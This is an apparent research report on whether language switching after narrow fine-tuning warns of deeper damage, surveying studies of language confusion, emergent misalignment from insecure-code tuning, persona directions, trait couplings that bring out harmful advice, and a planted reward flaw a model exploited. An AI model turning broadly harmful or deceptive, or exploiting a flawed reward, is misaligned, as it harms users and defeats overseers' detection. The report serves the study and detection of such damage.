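# Language switching as an early warning sign of damage from narrow fine-tuning

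## Narrow fine-tuning, language switching and the warning-sign claim

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works. A firm may fine-tune a general chatbot on its own support tickets, and a researcher may fine-tune one on a few thousand examples of a single kind to see what else changes. Usually the model improves at the task and otherwise changes little. Occasionally it also starts to behave oddly, for example by answering an English question in Chinese or a request for a recipe with Python code. A short program can count these oddities, but deeper changes, such as a new tendency to give harmful advice, take far more work to find. The warning-sign claim is that the oddities signal the deeper changes early enough for someone to act.

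### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning adjusts those weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with pairs of a prompt x and an example reply y. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as minimizing the sum of −log π(y | x) over the dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after x. Training therefore makes the example replies more probable, token by token, and reinforces all their features, including language, length and layout. It does not directly correct mistakes that the examples never contain. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for inspecting Alibaba's Qwen models, notes that SFT rewards matching the target reply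 but provides no explicit signal against slipping into another language.

Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model that developers have fitted to people's rankings of answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning on replies thousands of tokens long gives the model about a thousand times less information per token than supervised training does. A reward for correct answers alone also doesn't depend on the language of the reply. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 mixed languages and that its developers tried to fix this by adding a reward for language consistency.

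LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works with both SFT and reinforcement learning. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. The model computes with W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the smallest LoRA add-on has about 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA, despite training far fewer parameters, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets.

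A fine-tune is narrow when its data cover one task, style or topic. It can change the model's internal activity even on unrelated text, although people ordinarily expect it to change how the model performs the task "and little else" (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 narrowly tuned models with that of the originals on random web text. The difference over the first few tokens often revealed the training topic. In a model tuned on false facts about cake baking, it pointed toward the word "culinary" even on text unrelated to food. The likely cause is overfitting, in which training adds a theme everywhere because every example shares it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

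### Language switching and its look-alikes

Language switching happens when a model replies, wholly or partly, in a language that the user neither used nor asked for. Researchers mostly call it language confusion, a term from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). For example, a model asked a question in Arabic may answer entirely in English, switch from Arabic to English after some lines, or write good Arabic with one English word in it.

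The extent of a switch is a poor guide to how much has gone wrong inside the model, because a single token can determine whether a long passage comes out in unwanted English. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the token at that point with the one a multilingual version of the model produced. The share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages.

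Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found stray fragments of unrelated languages, such as Japanese or Russian, in replies that were otherwise in correct Korean. These fragments were more common in models that had undergone preference training or reinforcement learning than in their base models. Later training can therefore introduce such slips, which is at least consistent with using them as a sign that training has disturbed something.

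Much language mixing is normal. Bilingual people routinely alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching, and Japanese writers use the English letters "AI" in Japanese sentences. Users also invite switches by mixing languages in their prompts. Oh and colleagues looked at 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and the user stated the language of the reply in only 45. Models guess badly when the language isn't stated. Given English sentences containing Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 gave the expected English reply just 8.8% of the time. In the Korean–English tests, an explicit instruction brought every model close to a perfect score, so the difficulty was in inferring which language the user wanted. A check for damage should therefore use prompts that are in one language and don't mention another.

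Format drift happens when a fine-tuned model uses its trained output format on prompts that call for a different one. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, an older 13-billion-parameter model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model also answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it did the same with more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

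Wang and colleagues count the language of the examples as part of their format, along with length, punctuation and capitals. So if a developer tunes a model on Spanish replies and it then answers English questions in Spanish, that is format drift, which the training data explain. The data don't seem to explain why a model tuned only on English would answer in Chinese. Both switches are surface anomalies, oddities of output that a simple program can count, but the unexplained one is the more interesting candidate for a warning sign.

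### Counting switches

The standard measure is the line-level pass rate, which Marchisio and colleagues define as the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. A program splits each reply at its line breaks and runs a small language classifier, fastText, on each line of more than four words. It skips shorter lines because the classifier is less reliable on them.

Suppose a model gives these ten replies to ten prompts in Russian.

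| Reply | Content | Every checked line in Russian? | Every word in Russian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Two Russian lines each | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Two English lines | No | No |
| 8 | Two Russian lines, then a full line of English | No | No |
| 9 | One Russian line containing one English word | Yes | No |
| 10 | Two Russian lines, then "Good luck!" | Yes | No |

Eight of the ten replies pass, so the line-level pass rate is 80%. Reply 9 passes because the classifier gives each line a single label, and reply 10 passes because its sign-off is too short to check.

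Other measures give different results for the same ten replies. Oh and colleagues check only whether most of a reply's sentences are in the expected language. At one sentence per line, reply 8 would also pass, giving 90%. The response pass rate in *TLPO* (2026), a paper on training models out of language confusion, requires every word to be in the right character set, which gives 60%. Studies can also mean different things by "pass rate". *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the line-level pass rate as a share of lines, which here would be 17 of 20 checked lines, or 85%.

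How switches are counted matters for a warning sign because working models rarely switch languages. Deng and colleagues counted any reply with even one character in an unwanted script. After ordinary SFT on large mixed-language datasets, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models usually switched into Chinese, Russian or Korean in about 1% of replies or fewer, and in 3.45% in the worst case. At a rate of 1%, a sample of ten replies has about a 90% chance of containing no switch. Counting by script catches a lone Chinese character in a Thai sentence, which language classifiers tend to miss, but it can't distinguish Spanish from English because they share a script.

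### What counts as damage

"Damage" covers at least three things. Lost capability means that the model does worse on tasks it used to handle. Lost refusals mean that it complies with harmful requests it used to decline. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or deceptive behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues also require that both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and that the change not simply reflect lost capability. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore doesn't qualify just because it continues to give bad medical advice.

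These kinds of damage don't always occur together. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Models tuned to drop their refusals showed the reverse pattern. Capability doesn't always fall when safety does, either. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tuned small models on harmless data and then sent them harmful requests. The smallest Llama complied more often as its general test scores fell, whereas the smallest Gemma complied more often as its scores rose.

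The value of language switching as a warning sign depends on which kind of damage it indicates. A link to lost capability is close to trivial, since keeping to the user's language is itself a capability. The claim is useful only if switching also helps developers detect changes in refusals or misalignment. Format drift alone doesn't count as deep damage either. It often comes early in training, as Jin and colleagues note, and may leave the model's deeper knowledge intact.

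### The claim in three parts

The claim is that an increase in language switching or another surface anomaly, compared with the same model before narrow fine-tuning, predicts broader damage early enough and with few enough resources to be worth checking. This requires three conditions, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. Association. The anomaly must be commoner in damaged models than in undamaged ones. Sensitivity is the share of damaged fine-tunes that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of undamaged fine-tunes that it flags. A useful check needs the one well above the other.
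2. Lead time. The anomaly must appear before the damage is otherwise visible. Developers can test this on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, by counting the steps between the alarm and the harmful change.
3. Cost. The anomaly must be cheaper to measure than the damage itself.

Low effort looks like the easiest condition for a language check to meet, since the check needs short replies and a small classifier. The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built for emergent misalignment has 3,202 test items, with ten sampled replies to each free-form prompt and two judge models to score them. But many researchers use much smaller tests, sometimes with fewer than ten questions and one judge. The results of these small tests shift with the choice of questions, judge and scoring threshold, but the tests take little effort to run and look for misalignment directly.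 A language check therefore has to offer some advantage over them as well as over the full benchmark.

To show that a warning sign is associated with damage, researchers need to compare damaged models with undamaged ones that were fine-tuned in a similar way. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, one without any chat training, on either secure or insecure code. Both versions answered every question with code, but only the insecure version gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Treating code replies as a sign of misalignment would therefore have given perfect sensitivity but a false alarm rate of 100%. Comparing the insecure version only with the original model would have hidden this problem. Domingues and colleagues avoid it by using matched controls, which are trained on the same prompts but with harmless replies.

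Even a perfect association between language switching and damage would not show that switching is an early warning, because the switching could start after the damage. Suppose that, in a set of finished models, every damaged model switches languages and no undamaged one does, but the harmful answers began at step 200 of training and the switching at step 300. A developer could have found the damage sooner by asking the model a few questions. The two changes might also share a cause, such as too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The developer would then learn little from the switching that the training settings didn't already show.

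Something like this has already happened to other proposed signs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tracked models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Earlier work had reported abrupt shifts inside the LoRA matrices as a signature of emergent misalignment, but these shifts did not consistently follow the models' behavior during training. The models' apparently rapid recovery also largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

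## Why one small update could change both language and behavior

A statistical link between language switching and harmful behavior would be easier to trust if there were a reason for one update to change both. To look for one, we start with how a model ends up writing a word in the wrong language.

### How a switch starts

To choose each token, a language model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which produce a list of numbers called the hidden state. From this it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random from a shortlist of the most probable ones. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) say a confusion point arises when this shortlist contains a token in a different language from the token before. Nie and colleagues use the term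 more narrowly, only for tokens the model actually writes.

Random sampling explains only some switches. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic and Korean. At the confusion points, the wrong-language token was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top token reduced the share of replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

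A small update can change which language a model writes in when the right-language and wrong-language tokens have similar logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the wrong one has 9.5, and all other tokens have negligible probability. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so the right token has a 62% chance. If an update raises the wrong token's logit by 1, that chance drops to 38%, though the model may still know Arabic as well as before. Language switching is therefore sensitive to small updates, but this arithmetic gives no reason to expect it to be more sensitive to harmful updates than to harmless ones.

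Part of the competition comes from a standing bias toward tokens with long output vectors. A token's logit is the product of the hidden state's length, the length of the token's output vector e and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts such as Arabic or Thai. Correcting for length can push the wrong-language tokens far down the ranking. However, vector length can't explain switches between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has no Chinese or Japanese tokens in the longest 5%, yet 0.38% of its replies to coding problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew contained Chinese or Japanese characters.

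Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, the gate in their paper's title, that reads the hidden state, predicts which scripts may come next and blocks the others. They trained it on the model's own length-corrected predictions, without changing the model's weights. In Qwen3-8B, the gate cut stray Chinese and Japanese from 4.5% to 0.1% of replies and stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, with no change in translation quality. This suggests that the hidden state usually holds enough information to choose the right language even when the output goes wrong. Such a filter also hides the warning sign, so developers who use one have to count language switches in the unfiltered model's output.

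### What builds up before a switch

Deng and colleagues analyzed the hidden state with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites it as a combination of many learned directions, or features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the features for Chinese, they subtracted each feature's average activation on other languages from its average on Chinese text. They then tracked the pre-activation, the feature's value before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero.

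In replies that switched unexpectedly to Chinese, the pre-activation of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch. To test whether this rise helped cause the switch, Deng and colleagues replaced the hidden state x with x − λd just before the switch, where d is the direction of the Chinese feature and λ sets how much to remove. The more they removed, the fewer switches occurred. Removing the English feature instead made little difference.

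Their training method, SASFT, builds on this result. It adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f(x) − α)

Here f(x) is the pre-activation of an unwanted language's feature, and α is its usual value for the language of the text. On a Thai sentence, for instance, the Chinese feature adds no penalty until it exceeds its usual level for Thai. Deng and colleagues tested the method on five models, with three unwanted languages and two dataset sizes. It cut switching by more than half compared with ordinary SFT in 23 of the 30 cases, and it largely preserved benchmark scores.

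A developer might therefore see a Chinese-language feature become more active before the model writes any Chinese characters. Tracking that feature could give a more sensitive warning than counting switches, but it requires an autoencoder trained for that model, which takes much more work. Deng and colleagues tested languages and ordinary tasks, not harmful behavior, so their results explain the language switch but leave open whether anything else has changed.

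### Four possible links

An update could leave a model both switching languages and behaving badly in at least four ways.

| Picture | Mechanism | Prediction | What a switch would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disturbance | The update moves weights that many unrelated behaviors share | Both problems rise together, even when the training data contain neither | Other behavior has probably changed |
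| Separate lessons | The data contain both the language and the harmful behavior, and the model learns each | Removing one from the data leaves the other | Little that reading the data wouldn't |
| Language changes content | The model behaves differently in the new language | Harmful answers cluster in the switched replies | Which replies to read |
| Coincidence | The two problems have different causes | No association remains once training conditions match | Nothing about harm |

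These explanations can be true of different fine-tunes, or partly true of the same one. Switching languages might itself change what a model says, since models can answer the same question differently in different languages, but this can't explain harmful replies that stay in the user's language.

Researchers could use the gate to test whether answering in the wrong language causes the harm. They would take a model that both switches and misbehaves, block the switches, and ask the same questions again. If the language causes the harm, most of the harmful answers should disappear. Under the other three explanations, they should remain, but in the right language. Zhang and colleagues measured translation, knowledge and coding with the gate in place, but not harmfulness.

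### Does a narrow update disturb everything?

General disturbance doesn't by itself explain why training on a few examples would change unrelated answers. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* and call these unrelated changes fine-tuning spillover.

In a toy model with two weights, a and b, the output for the input (p, q) is ap + bq. Training the model to raise its output on (1, 0) by 1 increases a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. The output on (0, 1) stays the same, but the output on (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6 because that input also uses a.

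In a larger model, the fine-tuning examples determine a set of directions in which the weights can easily move. For any other group of prompts, let g be the smallest average response of the model's outputs to a unit step in any of those directions. (The average here is a root mean square.) Awasthi and colleagues prove, under smoothness conditions and for a model trained on squared error whose weights stay near their starting point, that

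average squared change on the other prompts ≥ c × (g × r / s)²

where r is the size of the correction that the examples demand, s is the greatest sensitivity of the examples' outputs to the weights, and c is a constant. Keeping the update small doesn't remove the problem, since the weights still have to move far enough to fit the examples. In experiments on small synthetic models, a penalty on weight movement did reduce movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover. Inputs far from the training examples could change more than nearby ones.

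This supports the idea that narrow training can have broad effects, but it offers only limited support for using a language check to detect harm. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, and Awasthi and colleagues did not test it on language models. More importantly, g depends on the prompts. A fine-tune could overlap heavily with the prompts that test language and hardly at all with those that test for harm, or the reverse. The bound also covers only the size of a change, so an answer that becomes more polite counts as spillover just as much as one that becomes dangerous.

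Evidence from language models suggests that the content of the training data matters a great deal. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares models tuned on misaligned and aligned examples from the same domains. The misaligned examples led to broad misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35.00%, while the aligned ones rarely produced any. If training on a narrow domain were enough by itself, both sets of models should have become broadly misaligned. General disturbance could still explain the difference, though. A model that already gives good advice needs little correction to fit more good advice, so r may have been much smaller in the aligned runs. A fairer comparison would match the size of the correction as well as the topic.

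*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It identifies a small set of persona directions, where a persona is a character that a model can write as. These directions exist before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated domains. Removing them from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. But removing the same directions from the weight updates left broad misalignment at 26.6%.

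That last result is some evidence against the view that misalignment is merely a by-product of where in the model the updates occur. It doesn't rule that view out, because other weight changes might produce the same internal activity. Still, if harmful behavior depends on particular persona directions, language will change with it only when something connects those directions to the choice of language.

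### Links the model has already learned

Earlier training could create such a connection. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created some on purpose. They first trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on documents about invented characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of a character's two traits.

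After both stages, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of test replies, depending on the model and character. For example, a model tuned only to explain science like a duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. After either stage alone, the untrained trait appeared in none of the replies.

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether any further fine-tuning would have this effect by tuning Qwen on similar traits that the documents had not linked to the harmful one, such as explaining science like a teacher. The untrained trait then appeared in 0% to 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the linked trait. If fine-tuning had only disturbed the model generally, the gap should have been much smaller. The simple version of the separate-lessons explanation also fails, since the final dataset contained only duck-themed science and never mentioned friendships.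 The links can also form chains. When one set of documents joined traits A and B and another joined B and C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of replies.

A surface style and a harmful behavior can therefore become linked. But Hahm and colleagues trained the style deliberately and the harm followed, whereas a warning sign would have to appear alongside the harm without being trained. None of their tests involved a change of language. Switching to a particular language could conceivably be a warning sign if the original training text often associated that language with a certain kind of character. Even if such links exist, switching would be limited as a general check, because fine-tuning that brings out a different harmful character might not cause it.

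When the new language appears in the training data, the model is more likely to have learned the language and the behavior separately. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on replies that are always in Spanish and always in capitals, using a prompt that includes an instruction to speak Spanish. When that instruction is removed after training, the model writes in capitals but mostly doesn't reply in Spanish. A plausible reason is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has little to reinforce.

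The separation may be less clean than this suggests. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports a rerun on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the model's own Spanish answers to 4,681 harmless prompts, converted to capitals. Every style-related instruction suppressed both the Spanish and the capitals. So the model may not learn two traits separately, even when a program can count them separately. Both traits are surface habits, and neither experiment shows whether a language and a harmful behavior would be easier to separate.

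### When the reward ignores language

Reinforcement learning can loosen a model's language for reasons unrelated to harm. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning before an answer. They use "language drift" for reasoning that becomes nonstandard or hard for people to follow, and they consider training that rewards only a correct final answer. Their measure is

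drift(π) = average over prompts of KL(P ‖ π)

where P is the distribution of human writing, π is the model, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a measure of how badly one distribution matches another. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to things that people do write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the answer. They gradually blend any starting model with another that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. The reward never falls below its starting level, but the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero, so drift grows without bound. Drift under SFT on written-out reasoning does have a finite limit, because a model that gave almost no probability to the reasoning in its training examples would fit them badly.

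The theorems describe what can happen, and Sullivan and Koller say that outcome-only reinforcement learning permits drift but does not itself cause it. An SFT run could even drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

The finite limit for SFT may also be too large to be reassuring. It grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training distribution. If each token of a 100-token text is twice as probable in human writing as in the training distribution, the ratio for the whole text is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Narrow datasets tend to make these ratios bigger, so the guarantee is weakest for the narrow fine-tuning this report is about. The proof also assumes that the training distribution gives every possible text some probability. A distribution that contained only English would break that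 assumption, and the theorem would then provide no limit.

The experiments used three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a set of school math problems. Sullivan and Koller measured drift indirectly by giving other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asking them to guess the answer. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement in score came from learning to stop after its first answer. This fits their hypothesis that drift accompanies the discovery of new behavior.

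It is uncertain whether any of this applies to language switching. Sullivan and Koller doubt in a footnote that mixing languages counts as drift under their definition, since bilingual people do it too. Still, one might expect a reward that ignores language to produce the mixed English and Chinese in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning. After such training, a switch in the reasoning can be explained without any harmful change, so coincidence deserves more weight and a language check is likely to raise more false alarms.

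### Do language and harmful personas share layers?

If the same layers controlled language and persona, it would be easier to explain how one update could disturb both. The choice of output language seems to depend heavily on late layers. In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) tuned four Llama and Gemma models to answer factual questions in one language and tested them in others. They counted correct answers in the question's language or English, then computed the share in the question's language.

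Tuning the smallest Llama on English shifted its answers to French questions heavily toward English but left its knowledge almost unchanged. It got 52.66% of the questions right, close to the 55.73% of a version tuned on French. Only 13.47% of its correct answers were in French, compared with 88.58% for the French-tuned version and 49.42% before any tuning.

Rahmati and colleagues then tuned parts of the English-tuned models on the other languages. Training the last six of the smallest model's 16 layers restored the response language better than training earlier layers did. In the larger models, they trained roughly the last half. A mixed dataset with only 200 examples per language brought the average share of correct answers in the right language to between 77.93% and 87.45%. Most of the languages were European. Also, repairing the problem by training late layers doesn't prove that it began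 in those layers.

Evidence from Llama 3 8B supports the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues read off the most likely next tokens at each layer of the model. English dominated the early and middle layers even when the model replied correctly in another language. In those replies, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but this shift failed at the points where the model switched to the wrong language. The neurons with the most influence on the wrong token were also concentrated in the last few layers, and editing just 100 neurons substantially reduced the language confusion.

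*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that persona changes were clearest somewhat earlier, in the middle layers. Misaligned training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Features for output structure dominated the later layers.

The division is only approximate. Middle layers feed into later ones, so a changed persona could still affect the language, and Deng and colleagues note that language features also appear before the final layer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a harmful direction from the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned replies across 50 pairs, and cautions that this direction may also encode differences in content or style. An apparent overlap between the harmful direction and a language feature might therefore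 reflect how the replies were written rather than a shared cause.

Researchers could test the division by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same harmful examples, changing only the middle layers in one and only the final layers in the other. If the division holds, the first copy should misbehave in the user's language, and a language check would miss it. The second might switch languages but otherwise behave normally, so the check would raise a false alarm. An ordinary fine-tune that adjusts every layer could produce both changes at once without either causing the other.

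## Multilingual fine-tuning experiments on response language

A language switch is weak evidence of damage if the training data already account for it. Researchers have long wanted chatbots to answer people in their own language, so many experiments help show when the data account for a switch. Most of this work treats the wrong language as the fault to fix and measures little else apart from test scores.

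### The first comparisons

Marchisio and colleagues released the Language Confusion Benchmark in 2024. It tests whether a model answers in the language of the question (the monolingual part) and whether it answers in another language when an English prompt asks it to (the cross-lingual part). Base models and chat models tuned mainly on English were the most prone to confusion. Confusion increased with complex prompts and with a high sampling temperature, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often. Multilingual SFT, preference tuning and worked examples in the prompt all reduced confusion, but none eliminated it.

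In the same year, Chen, Ji and colleagues compared tuning one model on many languages with tuning a separate model for each in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. With the same amount of computing, the multilingual model did as well or better.

Newer models do better on the benchmark, depending on whether English words in a reply count as failures. *TLPO* reports results for four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, averaged over Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When English words are allowed, 96.12% of replies pass the monolingual part and 93.66% pass the cross-lingual part. When a single English word counts as a failure, the figures fall to 83.48% and 43.88%.

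### Matching replies to prompts

The amount of English in the training data seems to affect response language less than whether each reply is in the language of its prompt. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 20,000 instructions in more than 60 languages in *CC-TUNING*. They compared plain SFT on this dataset with several alternatives. One added an English copy of every example, and another added translation exercises. A third, SDRRL, added material that often paired a prompt in one language with a reply in another. Their own method, CC-Tuning, took internal activity from an English translation of each prompt and added it to the model's processing of the original.

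Ye and colleagues then ran a language classifier on the replies. Only SDRRL frequently led to answers in the wrong language. Neither doubling the dataset with English nor adding English activity inside the model caused the problem, probably because the English replies still followed English prompts, so the examples taught the model to reply in the user's language. English-only data doesn't teach this, and when Rahmati and colleagues tuned a small Llama on such data, the model answered many French questions in English. The replies in Ye and colleagues' tests had at most 40 tokens, which left little room for a switch partway through.

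On three tests of language understanding, SDRRL lowered all of Llama's average scores relative to plain SFT but raised two of Qwen's three, one of them from 70.06% to 80.67%. So training that disrupts the language of a model's replies doesn't necessarily make the model worse at everything else.

### Good examples or a penalty for bad ones

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that models confuse languages because SFT never directly penalizes the wrong language. They tracked two model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, through their original training. Both pure Korean text and Korean text with foreign words mixed in became steadily more probable, so the models were not learning to avoid the mixture.

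Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned one model from each family on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a good reply in Korean and a bad one in English. They compared three methods:

- Plain SFT uses only the good replies.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a penalty to SFT that grows as the bad reply becomes more likely relative to the good one.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two replies.

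At a high temperature, only 0.5% of the original OLMo2's replies had more than 90% of their sentences essentially in Korean. ORPO and plain SFT both raised that share to 96.8%, while DPO raised it to only 52.1%. So keeping the replies in Korean didn't require an explicit penalty. Compared with SFT, ORPO made mixed-language text much less probable relative to pure Korean, but this hardly affected what the models wrote. Neither ORPO nor SFT noticeably lowered scores on Korean multiple-choice questions.

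*TLPO* found that SFT did much more damage. It compares the same three methods with its own method, token-level policy optimization, which changes the model only at the confusion point. The training program takes the 16 most probable tokens there and has the model continue each one for three more tokens to check whether the text is in the wrong language. It then lowers the probabilities of the wrong-language tokens and raises those of the right-language tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, if a wrong-language token has a probability of 50% and two right-language tokens have 30% and 20%, their training signals are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, which helps preserve the relative probabilities of the two right-language tokens.

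The table gives averages over the four models and four languages. Accuracy is the mean over ten tests, including math, science and instruction-following.

| Method | Replies passing, English allowed | Accuracy | Replies passing, English counted as wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| SFT | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
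| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| Token-level optimization | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

The SFT accuracy scores are identical under both rules, even on the individual tests, presumably because they come from the same tuned models. Those models look repaired when English is allowed, but under the strict rule they look worse than before. On the benchmark's monolingual part, the failures were mostly small. Only 62.75% of replies passed the strict rule, although 98.12% of words did. On English math problems with an instruction to answer in another language, the share of words that passed fell from 77.17% to 52.33%, so much more of the text was in English.

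This is a problem for using language switching as a warning sign. SFT lowered the models' accuracy by nearly eight points, yet a check that ignored English would have shown an improvement. A check that included English would have flagged SFT but missed DPO and ORPO, which lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points while the pass rate rose.

Lee and colleagues may have seen no such decline because they left out harder reasoning tests. In the *TLPO* experiments, SFT reduced accuracy on English grade-school math from 78.48% to 59.35% but barely changed accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions. The two studies also used different models and training data.

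Training on three wrong-language tokens also lowered the probability of other wrong-language tokens that had received no training signal, so a small update can shift the probabilities of many tokens in a language together. During reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a reply without language confusion and −1 for a reply with it, replies became progressively shorter. A shorter reply has fewer chances to switch languages, so a falling rate of switching can simply mean that the model is writing less.

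### The Pangolin experiment

In the next experiment, a model used a language on prompts other than those on which it had learned to use it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could act on facts it had only read about. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on descriptions of ten invented chatbots, with 300 rewordings of each. Pangolin answers in German, Barracuda in French and Narwhal in Spanish. The training texts included sample French conversations for Barracuda, but none in German for Pangolin or in Spanish for Narwhal. They trained a control model on the same texts without Pangolin's descriptions.

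Both models then went through reinforcement learning. Each prompt asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The control model never found the German bonus. It learned to write glowing reviews instead and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Both figures are averages over 50 runs.

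Berglund and colleagues also put the other two names, Barracuda and Narwhal, into the prompts, which had not appeared during reinforcement learning. The model used more German under these names too, but the increase was about a tenth as large for Barracuda as for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. French stayed at around 6% of replies for Barracuda, while Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15% of replies for Narwhal.

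Rewarding German is enough to explain why it spread to similar prompts. The Spanish is harder to explain because nothing rewarded it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the model had also learned, very weakly, to speak whatever language its description required. But the effect amounts to one or two replies in a thousand, and the descriptions had already linked Narwhal with Spanish.

A developer who wanted positive reviews could have learned from the sudden switch to German that the reward was broken. One German review received a reward of 10.333 with a sentiment score of only 0.333. However, the researchers had planted this flaw and chosen German as its symptom, and the experiment didn't test for harmful behavior.

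### Greek reasoning models

Fine-tuning can also remove language switching. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to write their reasoning in Greek when the question is in Greek. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 switched languages 16.4 times per 100 sentences of reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B switched 9.7 times. After fine-tuning, the rate was zero for every model.

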